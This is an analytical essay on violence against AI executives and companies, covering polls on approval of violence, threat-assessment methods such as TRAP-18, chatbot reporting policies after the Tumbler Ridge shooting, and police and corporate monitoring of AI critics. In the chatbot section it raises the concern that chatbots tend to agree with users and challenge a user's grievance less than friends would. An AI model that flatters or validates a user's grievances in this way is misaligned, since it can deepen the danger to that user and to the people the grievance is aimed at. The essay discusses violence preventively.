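Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, became a folk hero to some people online. They raised money for his defence and sold merchandise with his face on it. The manifesto that police attribute to him blames the health insurance industry for harming people on a large scale.

The case shows that an executive's killing can win wide approval without any apocalyptic message, as long as enough people already resent the industry. No movement had been warning that health insurers would end humanity. After the attack on Altman's home, Mowshowitz was likewise most alarmed by the reaction of ordinary Instagram users who had no connection to debates about AI risk.

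The best-known sign of approval is the Emerson College poll, in which 41 per cent of young voters accepted the killing. Other surveys produced very different figures, depending on the respondents and the questions. The table compares that poll with a survey by the Network Contagion Research Institute and Rutgers University, reported by Beliefnet; the Harvard Youth Poll (2025); a University of California, Davis survey, *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*; a Gallup article by Maese and Ritter, *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*; and Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026).

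| Survey | Respondents | What they accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson College | Voters aged 18–29 | The killing of Thompson | 41% |
| Rutgers, via Beliefnet | US adults | Destroying Tesla dealerships in protest | 39.8% |
| Harvard Youth Poll | Young Americans | Political violence in at least one of several circumstances | 39% |
| UC Davis survey | US adults | Violence for at least one of 20 political aims | 35.6% |
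| Maese and Ritter | Americans | Violence "sometimes OK" for a political goal | 16% |
| Verasight | US adults | Assaulting someone for a cause they support | about 7% |

None of these surveys asked about attacks on AI companies. The Tesla question is the closest, but many people who approved were probably thinking of Elon Musk's politics, and burning cars is not the same as killing someone. The high figures also come partly from the method, because a person who is offered 20 political aims has 20 chances to say yes.

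People can approve of violence in a poll without consequence, and some may do so to express anger at insurers or because they are imagining resistance to a dictatorship. In *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, Ryan Kennedy put two standard poll questions to 502 Americans in September 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask them to explain their answers. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) reports that far fewer people turned out to endorse political violence than recent polls had suggested. The results are preliminary, and some people may have backed away from an honest answer once they had to defend it.

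The UC Davis survey shows more directly that approval of violence can change while willingness to commit it does not. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of respondents who thought violence was justified for at least one aim rose from 32.3 to 35.6 per cent, but the share who were highly willing to commit it themselves did not change. A later paper, listed in the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*, found that support for political violence had fallen by mid-2026. Approval therefore did not rise steadily while warnings about AI became prominent.

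Approval could still do harm. Someone considering an attack may expect the admiration Mangione received, and acquaintances who think an executive deserves to die may be less likely to report a threat against him. A question about the respondent's own willingness to use violence would not measure either effect.

### Does violence serve its cause?

Yudkowsky writes that non-violent movements statistically succeed more often than violent ones. The figures people usually cite come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 per cent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy aims.

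Both comparisons could make violence look less effective than it is, because movements may turn to it when their cause is already hopeless. They also concern large campaigns and organised groups. A lone attacker is probably in a worse position, because he has no control over the next attacker and so cannot offer to end the violence in return for a new law.

Violence can still frighten one person into quitting, as when Dario Ringach stopped experimenting on monkeys. But his colleagues continued their animal research, and an AI company could replace a researcher or executive who quit.

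Experiments on public opinion are less one-sided. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues. It covered experiments in which people read about violent or non-violent protests. Reading about non-violent protest increased support for the protesters' cause by a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The estimated effect of reading about violent protest was −0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so it might have slightly reduced support, slightly increased it or made no difference.

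There is also evidence for a *radical flank effect*, in which extreme activists change how people see moderate ones. In two experiments with 2,772 participants on animal rights and climate campaigns, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate faction more when another faction of the same movement used tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

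This counts against Mowshowitz's claim that nothing hurts a cause more than violence. But the participants read about factions that were clearly separate. After a real attack, opponents try to obscure that separation, as some commentators did when they called the man accused in April a "PauseAI activist". Winning support from people who read a short description is also much easier than securing an international treaty. The evidence suggests that violence is very unlikely to bring about the AI policies its supporters want, even if it does not always reduce public sympathy for a movement.

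### Ways of speaking

Mowshowitz asks advocates to stop calling people at AI companies "murderers" or "evil", or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they believe it. He thinks advocates should still be free to say that building superhuman AI would kill everyone, because that is a claim about cause and effect. The research mostly supports this distinction. Kalmoe's experiments give a reason to avoid the language of combat, and studies of past campaigns against individuals give a reason to avoid dehumanising people, but neither gives a reason not to warn people about a danger.

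It also seems wise to mention lawful remedies along with the danger, and to say when they have worked. Yudkowsky does this when he describes legislators who changed a proposed ban on data centres after he pointed out a gap in it. Telling listeners that "time is running out" without giving them anything to do leaves them closer to the second step of the argument. Company leaders could follow the same advice by no longer claiming that nobody can stop or steer AI.

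Advocates who condemn violence have good reason to say both that it is wrong and that it would fail. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die may believe ordinary morality no longer applies, but the argument that violence would fail might still persuade him. If he thinks violence would delay the catastrophe, the moral argument might be the only one that could dissuade him.

None of this research supports speakers giving a lower estimate of the danger than they believe. Researchers could find out more by showing people the same warning with and without insults, and with and without a lawful remedy, then asking them about violence. Until then, a speaker who plays down the risk would be misleading the public for an unproven safety benefit.

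## How can someone moving toward violence be noticed and stopped?

Someone who knows the potential attacker usually has to notice the danger first and then tell somebody who can act. Trained staff should then carry out a threat assessment, in which they judge from the person's behaviour whether he is moving toward violence and try to steer him away from it. Police forces have used threat assessment for decades and its logic is sound, but there is little evidence on how many attacks it prevents.

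### The Secret Service study

In 1992 the US Secret Service began a study of everyone known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States since 1949. Robert Fein, a psychologist, and Bryan Vossekuil, a Secret Service agent, found 83 such people, who were responsible for 74 attacks and near-attacks up to 1996. Sixty-seven of the 83 had acted alone. A typical near-attacker had obtained a weapon and gone to a place where he expected to find his target. Presidents were the target in 25 cases and business executives in only three.

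Fein and Vossekuil concluded in *Assassination in the United States* (1999) that every attack or near-attack they studied was the end of an understandable process of thinking and action. Their guide for police, *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (1998), adds that the idea of an attack typically grew over weeks, months or years, which gives other people time to notice it.

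The study's best-known finding is that making a threat is different from posing one. None of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened either the target or the police. Yet two thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. Conversely, a person can make a threat without posing one. For example, a prisoner serving several life sentences who wants a transfer to another prison may write that he will kill the governor.

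Fein and Vossekuil still want police to investigate every threat. Their study covers only people who attacked or came close, so it leaves out anyone who made a threat and gave up after a police visit. They acknowledge that prompt responses may have stopped many such people.

The findings on motive may have held up less well. Fein and Vossekuil listed eight motives, including fame, revenge and a wish to die. According to extracts published by Good Authority, they thought only one lone attacker, Robert Kennedy's assassin Sirhan Sirhan, might have had a mainly political motive. A follow-up study found 56 attacks on American public figures between 1995 and 2015. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, written by one of the study's researchers, describes the near absence of a desire for fame as the most striking result. An investigator who expected every attacker to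 resemble those of the 1970s would therefore look for the wrong motive.

### From a report to a closed case

The Secret Service built a training and research centre, the National Threat Assessment Center, on this work. The centre's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for police, gives the example of a family who call the police about a relative. He has grown steadily angrier at the boss who fired him, blames the boss for his divorce and says he has nothing left to lose. He has committed no crime. Under the guide's procedure, his case would go through four stages.

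1. *A report comes in.* Staff first check whether anyone is in immediate danger. If the man is on his way to the office with a gun, officers go there at once and the assessment waits.
2. *Staff gather information about his behaviour.* They begin with a short inquiry: they talk to the family, to the man and to someone else who knows him well, and check criminal records and his public posts. If they are still worried, they also speak to former colleagues, neighbours and employers, because a man who is calm with his parents may frighten people at work.
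3. *They judge how concerned to be.* The guide lists twenty themes to explore, among them fixation, despair, recent changes in behaviour and access to weapons. It warns against using them as a checklist. Staff have to decide whether he poses a risk of violence now, whether or not he has made a threat.
4. *They manage the case.* They might help him find work, bring in a mediator or persuade him to leave his guns with a friend. If he has stalked or threatened someone, they may also seek a restraining order or a prosecution. They keep checking on him and close the case once the reasons for concern have gone.

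Fein and Vossekuil recommend ending contact gradually, since some people come to rely on the officer who visits them.

The guide recommends that police act at the first sign of concerning behaviour, which means investigating many harmless people. A sheriff's office in Florida, for example, automatically reviews police reports that mention a "quest for justice" or a desire to solve an unsolvable problem, and plenty of peaceful campaigners talk like that. Such a low threshold is defensible only if the first response is mild, such as a conversation, and staff close most cases quickly.

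Threat assessment is partly prediction, although the National Threat Assessment Center insists that it is not. Staff can help an angry man without estimating the odds that he will kill, but a small team has to decide whom to visit first. The unit in Los Angeles had only five detectives handling cases when the guide appeared. In 1998, Fein and Vossekuil acknowledged that an investigation is, at least in part, an effort to predict specific violence.

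### TRAP-18

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, or TRAP-18, a list of 18 items for assessing possible lone-actor terrorists. A trained assessor marks each item as present or absent, then uses their own judgement rather than a cut-off score. Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, divide the items into eight warning behaviours, which tend to appear close to an attack, and ten longer-term characteristics.

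| Warning behaviour | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause while work and social life deteriorate |
| Identification | Seeing himself as a warrior, as the agent of a cause or as the equal of earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apart from the planned attack, often to test whether he can do it |
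| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party that he intends to do harm |
| Last resort | Signs that he thinks he has to use violence, and soon |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police |

The ten characteristics are:

- a personal grievance joined with moral outrage
- an ideology that justifies the attack
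- failure to gain acceptance by a group
- dependence on an online community
- a thwarted career
- thinking that has become rigid and contemptuous
- no lasting sexual relationship
- mental disorder
- tactical inventiveness
- a history of planned criminal violence

Most of the longer-term characteristics are common among people who never hurt anyone, so someone who shows only these normally calls for monitoring. A single warning behaviour is enough for active management, which can include interviews with the person and their family. Guldimann and Meloy compare this to the difference between a storm watch and a storm warning.

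The TRAP-18 items describe known attackers fairly well. In a sample of 111 lone-actor terrorists, each of four warning behaviours (pathway, fixation, identification and leakage) was present in at least 77 per cent. But studies with a comparison group are more useful. One study looked at 58 American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 had committed non-violent crimes. The number of items present sorted 76 per cent of them into the correct group, whereas calling them all violent would have been right for 52 per cent.

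Another study compared 33 attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but had not attacked. The attackers more often showed the behaviours called pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. They were less likely to have made a direct threat, which agrees with the Secret Service's finding. Amman and colleagues, including Meloy, report that professionals treat a cluster of those four behaviours as a sign of high or imminent risk.

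*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* pooled four studies that related TRAP-18 scores to violence and found a correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That may be an overestimate, since well-established tools for predicting other kinds of violence and reoffending reach only about 0.3 to 0.5. In one of the four studies, the tool separated violent from non-violent people perfectly, but only two of the 44 people had been violent.

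All the studies were also retrospective, and researchers could already find out what each person had gone on to do, so hindsight may have influenced the scores. In one study of lone actors, the public records were so thin that researchers could not score half of the items in an average case. Assessors using the tools in the review usually agreed well with each other in research projects, but they agreed much less in one of the two studies of everyday practice.

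These studies also do not show how often the tool would raise a false alarm. A sample of attackers leaves out the fixated campaigners, fans and former husbands who never attacked anyone. The comparison groups help only a little, because they consist of offenders and people the authorities already considered dangerous. Because attacks are very rare, even a small error rate could mean that most of the people flagged are harmless.

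Even scoring people when reports about them arrive and then following them for years would not fully test TRAP-18. If an assessor flags a man, gets him treatment and he never attacks, no one can tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. Guldimann and Meloy acknowledge that professionals will usually never know what would have happened if they had not intervened. For now, TRAP-18 is best used as the review recommends for all these tools, as a reminder of what to look into and never as the only basis for a serious decision.

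### Police and psychiatric staff in one office

Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, set up in London in 2006, deals with people who are fixated on members of the royal family, politicians and other public figures. Police officers and National Health Service staff work there together. The idea for the centre and the concept of warning behaviours both came from research on people who had sent strange letters to the royal family or tried to approach them. A psychiatric nurse may recognise signs of an untreated illness in a letter that a police officer might put away because it shows no crime, and may know which local clinic to call.

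In 2010 the psychiatrist David James and his colleagues reported on the centre's first 100 cases. Eighty-six of the people had a psychotic illness. After the centre stepped in, local services admitted 57 to hospital and community teams took on another 26. Staff then reduced their level of concern to "low" in four cases out of five.

These results show that the centre got treatment for very ill people whom other services had missed, which is worth doing even if none of them would have attacked anyone. The results are weaker evidence that the centre prevented violence, because the staff rated their own success. A later comparison found fewer worrying communications and fewer contacts with the police after the centre intervened than before. But people come to the centre's attention when they are at their worst, so some would have calmed down anyway.

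The model may also work less well for people who are not psychotic. Someone who is angry and isolated but sane may have no illness to treat and no reason to accept help. Australia and New Zealand have set up similar centres, and Brooks and Barry-Walsh, one of whom works at New Zealand's, note that such centres have expanded into lone-actor violence more generally.

Evaluations of other prevention programmes are no better. The National Threat Assessment Center warns police chiefs that success may be hard to measure. If a city would otherwise have one lone-actor attack in fifty years, ten years without one after it sets up a threat assessment unit do not show that the unit works. Researchers could learn more by introducing units in some districts before others and counting threats, stalking and unwanted approaches, which are far more common than attacks. They still would not know whether fewer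 threats mean fewer killings.

### Why friends and relatives hesitate

None of this starts until somebody makes a report. Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans found in 2016 that friends may be better placed than relatives, teachers or clergy to notice that someone is considering violence. But people were reluctant to contact anyone who could help, mainly because they feared the consequences.

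Michele Grossman and Paul Thomas studied the same problem in Australia and Britain, partly by asking people what they would do in hypothetical cases. Most saw reporting as a way of looking after the person. They would first try to dissuade him themselves or talk to someone they trusted, and would go to the police only as a last resort. They worried that he would go to prison, that he would find out who had reported him, and that their family or community would turn against them. Many would rather speak face to face with a local officer than call a counter-terrorism hotline, and they wanted to be told what came of their report.

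Relatives' fears about reporting are reasonable. After David Kaczynski reported his brother to the authorities, he had to campaign to save him from the death penalty. A relative who suspects much less than murder has even more reason to wait. It would probably help if police could honestly say that a first report usually leads to a conversation, and if relatives could ask for advice without giving a name.

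The National Threat Assessment Center recommends offering several ways to report, including an app, a website and a phone line, staffing them day and night, and responding to every report. It cites research showing that people report more when they can do so anonymously or in confidence. But staff can't go back to an anonymous caller with questions, and a malicious caller risks little. A confidential system, in which staff know the caller's name but protect it, avoids most of these problems, though it requires callers to put more trust in the staff.

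### When only a chatbot hears it

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. According to the German broadcaster DW, she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its automated systems flagged conversations. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) gives the reason for the flag as "gun violence activity and planning".

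OpenAI staff considered telling the police at the time, but the company decided against it, as it confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others before contacting police, and judged that the conversations did not meet that standard. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that several employees recommended contacting Canadian police and that the company's leaders chose only to close the account.

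The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered a second account only after police released her name. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, also writes that she kept using the service. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". OpenAI has since changed its rules on referrals to the police and says it would now report the account it banned in June 2025.

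A report would have given police more than seven months to act, though nobody can know what they would have found or done, or whether they would have saved anyone. Unlike OpenAI, police could have visited her, spoken to her family and checked whether she could get hold of a gun.

Telling a chatbot about a planned attack is an unusual kind of leakage, because no human learns of it unless software flags the conversation and an employee reads it. The chatbot also replies, and Varga fears that chatbots tend to agree with users and so challenge a grievance less than friends and relatives would. He cites a man who exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion before he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to attack the queen. But a lonely man already planning an attack might also seek out such a companion, so the messages do not show that the chatbot made him more dangerous.

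Varga wants companies to look for patterns over weeks, such as growing fixation or rehearsal of an attack, and to agree on fixed routes for reporting to the police. His own firm has developed software that monitors conversations with AI, so he has an interest in the first proposal. The Tumbler Ridge case also supports the second proposal better, because OpenAI's system detected the problem and the difficulty was deciding what to do about it. His simplest suggestion, which takes almost no effort, is that assessors should ask which chatbots a person uses and what they talk about.

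The objection to more reporting is that it invades privacy. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, plots for novels and thoughts of suicide that they have told no one else. OpenAI has argued that reporting too readily causes distress, for instance when police turn up at the home of someone who meant no harm. In November 2026, a South Korean man's apparent joke about blowing up Anthropic's headquarters led to a police search. If users expect their words to reach the police, some will stop confiding in chatbots, perhaps including people a chatbot could have persuaded to seek help.

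A company that bans someone for planning violence has already decided that the conversation is serious. Threat assessment works best early, so waiting for proof that an attack is imminent makes it less effective. Under a better rule, trained staff would review such cases and send the worrying ones to a threat assessment unit, keeping emergency calls for immediate danger. Varga suggests written criteria and decisions that outsiders can audit later, which would let the public see how many harmless users the rule catches.

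### A message on a forum

Suppose that Robin, who has posted for a year on an online forum about the risks of AI, writes, "Nobody is coming to save us. Someone has to act." The forum's moderator has no training and has never met him.

The sentence is ambiguous. PauseAI's moderators saw similar words in December 2025 from the man now accused of attacking Altman's home, but campaigners also write such things before marches. It might hint at last resort, an item on the TRAP-18 list, but it mentions no violence. The moderator needs more information and can get some by reading Robin's earlier posts.

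- Has he changed recently, for example by dropping other subjects or becoming more hopeless?
- Does he keep returning to one person or company?
- Has he praised an attacker, or mentioned a weapon, a journey or a farewell?
- Has he lost a job, a partner or a place to live?

Then the moderator should ask Robin privately what he meant, and whether he has thought about hurting anyone. Fein and Vossekuil wrote their advice on interviews for investigators, but much of it applies here. People say more when the questioner is respectful, direct and willing to listen. The moderator can listen without agreeing, and can share Robin's fear of AI while saying plainly that violence is unacceptable.

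If Robin answers that he is organising a letter to his member of parliament, and nothing in his earlier posts contradicts him, the matter is probably over. The moderator can keep a short note in case something similar happens again.

Suppose instead that Robin says he has stopped sleeping, has left his job and no longer believes that politics can work, but denies wanting to hurt anyone. The moderator should tell another moderator, stay in touch with Robin and encourage him to see a doctor or talk to someone close to him. A forum member who knows him in person may be able to visit. The moderator can also describe the case to a local threat assessment unit or the police and ask for advice, without waiting for an explicit threat.

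If Robin names an executive and says he has bought a ticket to the city where she works, the moderator should call the police at once, save the messages and leave it to the police to warn her. A volunteer should no longer investigate at this point. The moderator should not promise at any stage to keep the conversation secret.

Several natural reactions could make things worse. Ignoring Robin could encourage him, since Fein and Vossekuil warn that some people take a lack of interest in their threats as permission. Mocking him in front of the other members could also do harm, because public humiliation and rejection can make life seem unbearable to someone already in crisis. Telling him that he would do something about the danger if he really believed in it could make things worse too.

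Banning Robin may be necessary to protect other members, but a ban alone cuts him off from people who might argue with him and leaves nobody watching. A moderator who has to ban a worrying member should report him first and, if possible, stay in touch with him privately. Posting Robin's name as a suspected terrorist would be worse, and unforgivable if he had meant a march. If the police find nothing, he should be able to return to the forum without the other members learning that someone reported him.

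## How can AI organisations protect people without treating critics as extremists?

AI organisations can guard the people an attacker could plausibly reach, and can investigate threats and preparations for violence without investigating opinions. It is less clear how often such protection only moves attacks elsewhere. Nobody knows yet whether giving the public more control over AI would prevent violence.

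### Does guarding one target endanger another?

Technology companies have been buying more security. Rory Moran, who oversees executive protection at United Security, told Dawn that he had seen "a clear uptick" in recent months. He has a commercial interest in reporting growth, but demand probably did rise after the firebombing at Sam Altman's home.

Some analysts fear *target substitution*, in which attacks shift from a protected target to a less protected one. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns that attackers who cannot get near a well-guarded executive may turn to infrastructure or to someone easier to reach, such as the local official who approved a data centre. Researchers, who rarely have bodyguards, could also become targets. If attackers do switch targets in this way, a company that protects only its leaders shifts some of their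 risk to others.

The attacks on AI targets so far are not evidence of this. The shots at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis came four days before the firebombing, so they can't have been a reaction to the security added after it. The man accused of the firebombing allegedly targeted one of the most prominent people in the industry rather than a substitute.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined how different kinds of international terrorism changed after governments introduced new defences. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, but kidnappings and other hostage-taking increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials outside them increased.

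A later study, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero, 2005), separated hijackers with terrorist aims from the rest, many of whom wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. Security measures such as screening reduced hijackings by the second group but had no clear effect on the terrorists. If terrorists kept hijacking planes about as often as before, it is less clear that metal detectors led them to switch to kidnapping.

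Other defences seem to have pushed little violence or crime elsewhere. Simon Perry and colleagues (2017), in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, found that attacks and deaths fell after Israel built its West Bank barrier, with little sign that attackers switched to other targets. Much else changed in the conflict during those years, so the barrier may not explain the whole fall. For ordinary crime, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make offences harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere in 26 per cent of the comparisons they examined. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places without the new protection, perhaps because offenders did not know where the protection ended.

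Whether an attacker who can't reach one target will switch to another probably depends on what he wants. In 1972 Arthur Bremer, acting alone, set out to kill President Nixon, could not get close enough, and shot the presidential candidate George Wallace instead. Bremer mainly wanted to be famous, so another politician served his purpose. The man who killed the physicist Nuno Loureiro had known him since their student days, and protecting Loureiro would hardly have led him to attack another physicist. Someone who wants to attack the AI industry in general is more like Bremer, and so more likely to switch targets.

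### Who should be covered

Attackers may switch to less protected targets, which is a reason to protect more people while still protecting executives. Earlier attacks on scientists also support wider protection, because they often injured people the attacker had not chosen. Two of the people Kaczynski wounded were assistants who each opened a package addressed to a professor, and one of the Mexican bombs wounded a security guard.

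A sensible protection plan should cover everyone who meets visitors or opens post, including contractors such as security guards, as well as the families of staff who receive threats and researchers who have become publicly known. Ellis and colleagues describe how a guard had to deal with a man who entered Anthropic's lobby in April 2026 carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. The reporter Daniel Boguslaw notes that guards at Anthropic and OpenAI later authorised a strike over stalled pay talks, and that a union leader asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour.

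Local officials are a harder case because a company that paid for a councillor's security while asking for his vote would give residents good reason to distrust him. It would be better for the council or the state to pay, and for the company to pass on any threats it hears about.

Lubrano recommends building enough redundancy into infrastructure that no single failure stops the whole system. This limits the damage wherever an attacker strikes. Like the other measures here, it doesn't require investigating neighbours' views on AI.

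### When crackdowns backfire

Governments can also try to prevent attacks by cracking down on the movement they think attackers come from. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009), Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte tested whether such crackdowns delay the next attack by deterring people or bring it sooner by causing a backlash.

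The study examined six British measures between 1969 and 1992. Only Operation Motorman, in which thousands of soldiers moved into paramilitary-controlled districts in July 1972, was followed by a lower risk of new attacks. Several of the others were followed by a higher risk, and overall the results supported backlash more than deterrence.

Internment without trial, which began in Northern Ireland in August 1971, shows how a backlash can start. Soldiers acting on poor intelligence arrested 342 people in the first sweep, many of whom had nothing to do with the violence. Each wrongful detention gave the man's relatives and neighbours a grievance of their own.

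The timing of attacks can't prove that the crackdowns caused them, since governments tend to act harshly when they already expect more violence. Northern Ireland also had armed organisations rooted in particular communities, and opponents of AI have nothing similar. The study is better evidence that a crackdown can backfire than of how likely a crackdown on opponents of AI would be to do so.

Dieter Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements is closer to the subject because those disputes were about a technology. He found that the authorities' response influenced a movement's course at least as much as the political opportunities open to it, and he favoured early engagement over repression. But he was comparing mass movements, and a lone actor may pay no attention to how the police treat a demonstration.

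Enforcement can also work, as the fall in arson after the arrests of Earth Liberation Front members suggests. Those arrests targeted people suspected of particular fires, whereas internment locked up bystanders. That difference probably matters more than how tough a measure sounds.

### Official warnings about anti-technology extremism

American agencies have begun to warn each other about hostility to technology, although it is not one of the FBI's public categories of extremism. In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished papers from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, where local, state and federal police share intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers* quotes WIRED as calling the new category "worryingly broad".

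Turning Point's *US Law Enforcement Prepares for “Anti-Tech” Unrest* (2026) cites a paper in which analysts predicted that disruption from AI could lead to mass protests within five years, and that these could turn into unrest and extremist violence. That could happen, and police should plan for more attacks of the kind that have already occurred. But the prediction treats protest as an early stage of violence, even though nearly all protests end peacefully.

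Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) reports that the papers list monitoring a data centre as suspicious. Someone planning an attack might do that, but a journalist or a resident keeping a record of the noise might too.

Late in 2025, the Philadelphia police's intelligence centre told other agencies that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that police were also scanning social media for posts opposing the centres. (The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful assembly.) In a recent Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre nearby, so a search for people with that opinion would pick out most of the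 country.

Fusion-centre bulletins obtained by 404 Media similarly link people who campaign against Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates, with people who destroy the cameras.

In September 2026 the Justice Department warned people that they must notify the government if they further a foreign power's goals in any public activity, including demonstrations. Two days earlier, President Trump had posted that opposition to AI was a conspiracy leading back to China. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, interprets the warning as a threat to AI's opponents. He is inferring the connection, since the department named no particular protests, but the timing makes his reading plausible.

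These accounts come from reporters who are critical of the agencies and chose which passages to quote. The agencies may distinguish campaigners from attackers more carefully in other passages. Even so, a warning that mixes the two threatens free speech and is also poor police work, because officers who read thousands of ordinary complaints have less time for the few people preparing attacks.

A workable alternative to treating critics as extremists is to focus intelligence collection on true signs of violent intent and mobilisation, as Jordyn Abrams (2026) recommends in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*. The Counter Extremism Project similarly suggests looking for signs that someone has a specific target, is capable of attacking it and is moving toward action. It adds that the Soufan Center found hundreds of threatening posts about data centres, but these were a small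 fraction of the discussion.

### What Anthropic has been doing

Companies watch their critics too. In September 2026, Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. His main evidence was a job posting and a podcast interview with some of the company's security staff.

The posting was for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and it listed activism among those threats, along with terrorism, crime and hostile states. In the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described an alert from Samdesk, a risk-detection company. It gave his team about an hour's notice that a protest would start early, so they changed an executive's route to avoid it. Another member of the security team said the goal was to become more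 "proactive and predictive".

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but it had told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" so that it can notice escalation early. The Journal also reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it took to the police. Tracking behaviour over time is close to what threat assessment specialists recommend, provided that the behaviour really is concerning.

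Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeats Boguslaw's term for this, "pre-crime", which comes from science fiction about predicting crimes. The term is the critics' and does not appear in the published quotations from Anthropic. Every threat assessment unit tries to foresee violence, so the important questions are whom the company follows and why.

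The published evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its staff and tracks individuals who concern it, but does not show that it keeps files on peaceful activists. Listing activism as a threat makes such files more likely, and outsiders cannot check whether they exist.

A user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to the San Francisco police but would not show them the messages, citing its own policy. The police did not arrest him, and he later told a reporter that he had been joking. Reporting him was reasonable, since nobody at the company could know whether he was joking. Withholding the messages was much harder to defend, because the police had to rely on the company's summary of them. In the South Korean case in November, Anthropic reportedly did hand over the messages.

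Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the company, which could face serious liability if it kept quiet and a user then attacked someone. He also expects AI companies to report more people who pose no danger as public hatred of the companies grows. Failing to report a dangerous user can be worse. OpenAI did not report the user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, though Mother Jones (2026) notes that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by her.

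Anthropic has itself objected to surveillance by others. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and in a threat report that September (Anthropic, 2026) it counted systems "built to identify and monitor dissidents" as misuse of its products. A corporate security team that checks when a march starts is doing something much milder, but the company could still answer much of the criticism by publishing its rules. These might bar staff from opening a file on someone solely for lawful protest, and require them to record the behaviour that worried them and delete the file after a fixed period unless something new happens. An outside auditor could then check whether staff follow the rules.

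### Can accountability prevent violence?

Some researchers think accountability could stop people from becoming dangerous, while protection and policing deal with those who already are. The argument starts from the accountability gap, in which AI contributes to harm and the victim can't find anyone responsible. The Counter Extremism Project therefore recommends clear human responsibility for harmful AI decisions. It also wants data centre developers to disclose how much energy and water the centres need, and residents to be meaningfully consulted and have a way to appeal.

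Suppose a bank's software closes a man's account by mistake. Today he might get one automated refusal after another. Under the proposal, the bank would have to name an official who answers for the software's decisions, give him a reason, and let him appeal to a person with the power to reopen the account. He might still lose the appeal, but he would know who had decided and what he could do next.

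Abrams cites a survey published by Anthropic in which only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and only 31 per cent trusted their government to regulate it responsibly. The industry has also resisted some forms of accountability. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. While a California transparency bill was under debate, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a non-profit advocate who supported the bill. The company was looking into whether Elon Musk was behind such groups. Whatever the legal merits, a visit like that is likely to make critics feel that the ordinary channels for raising concerns are hostile.

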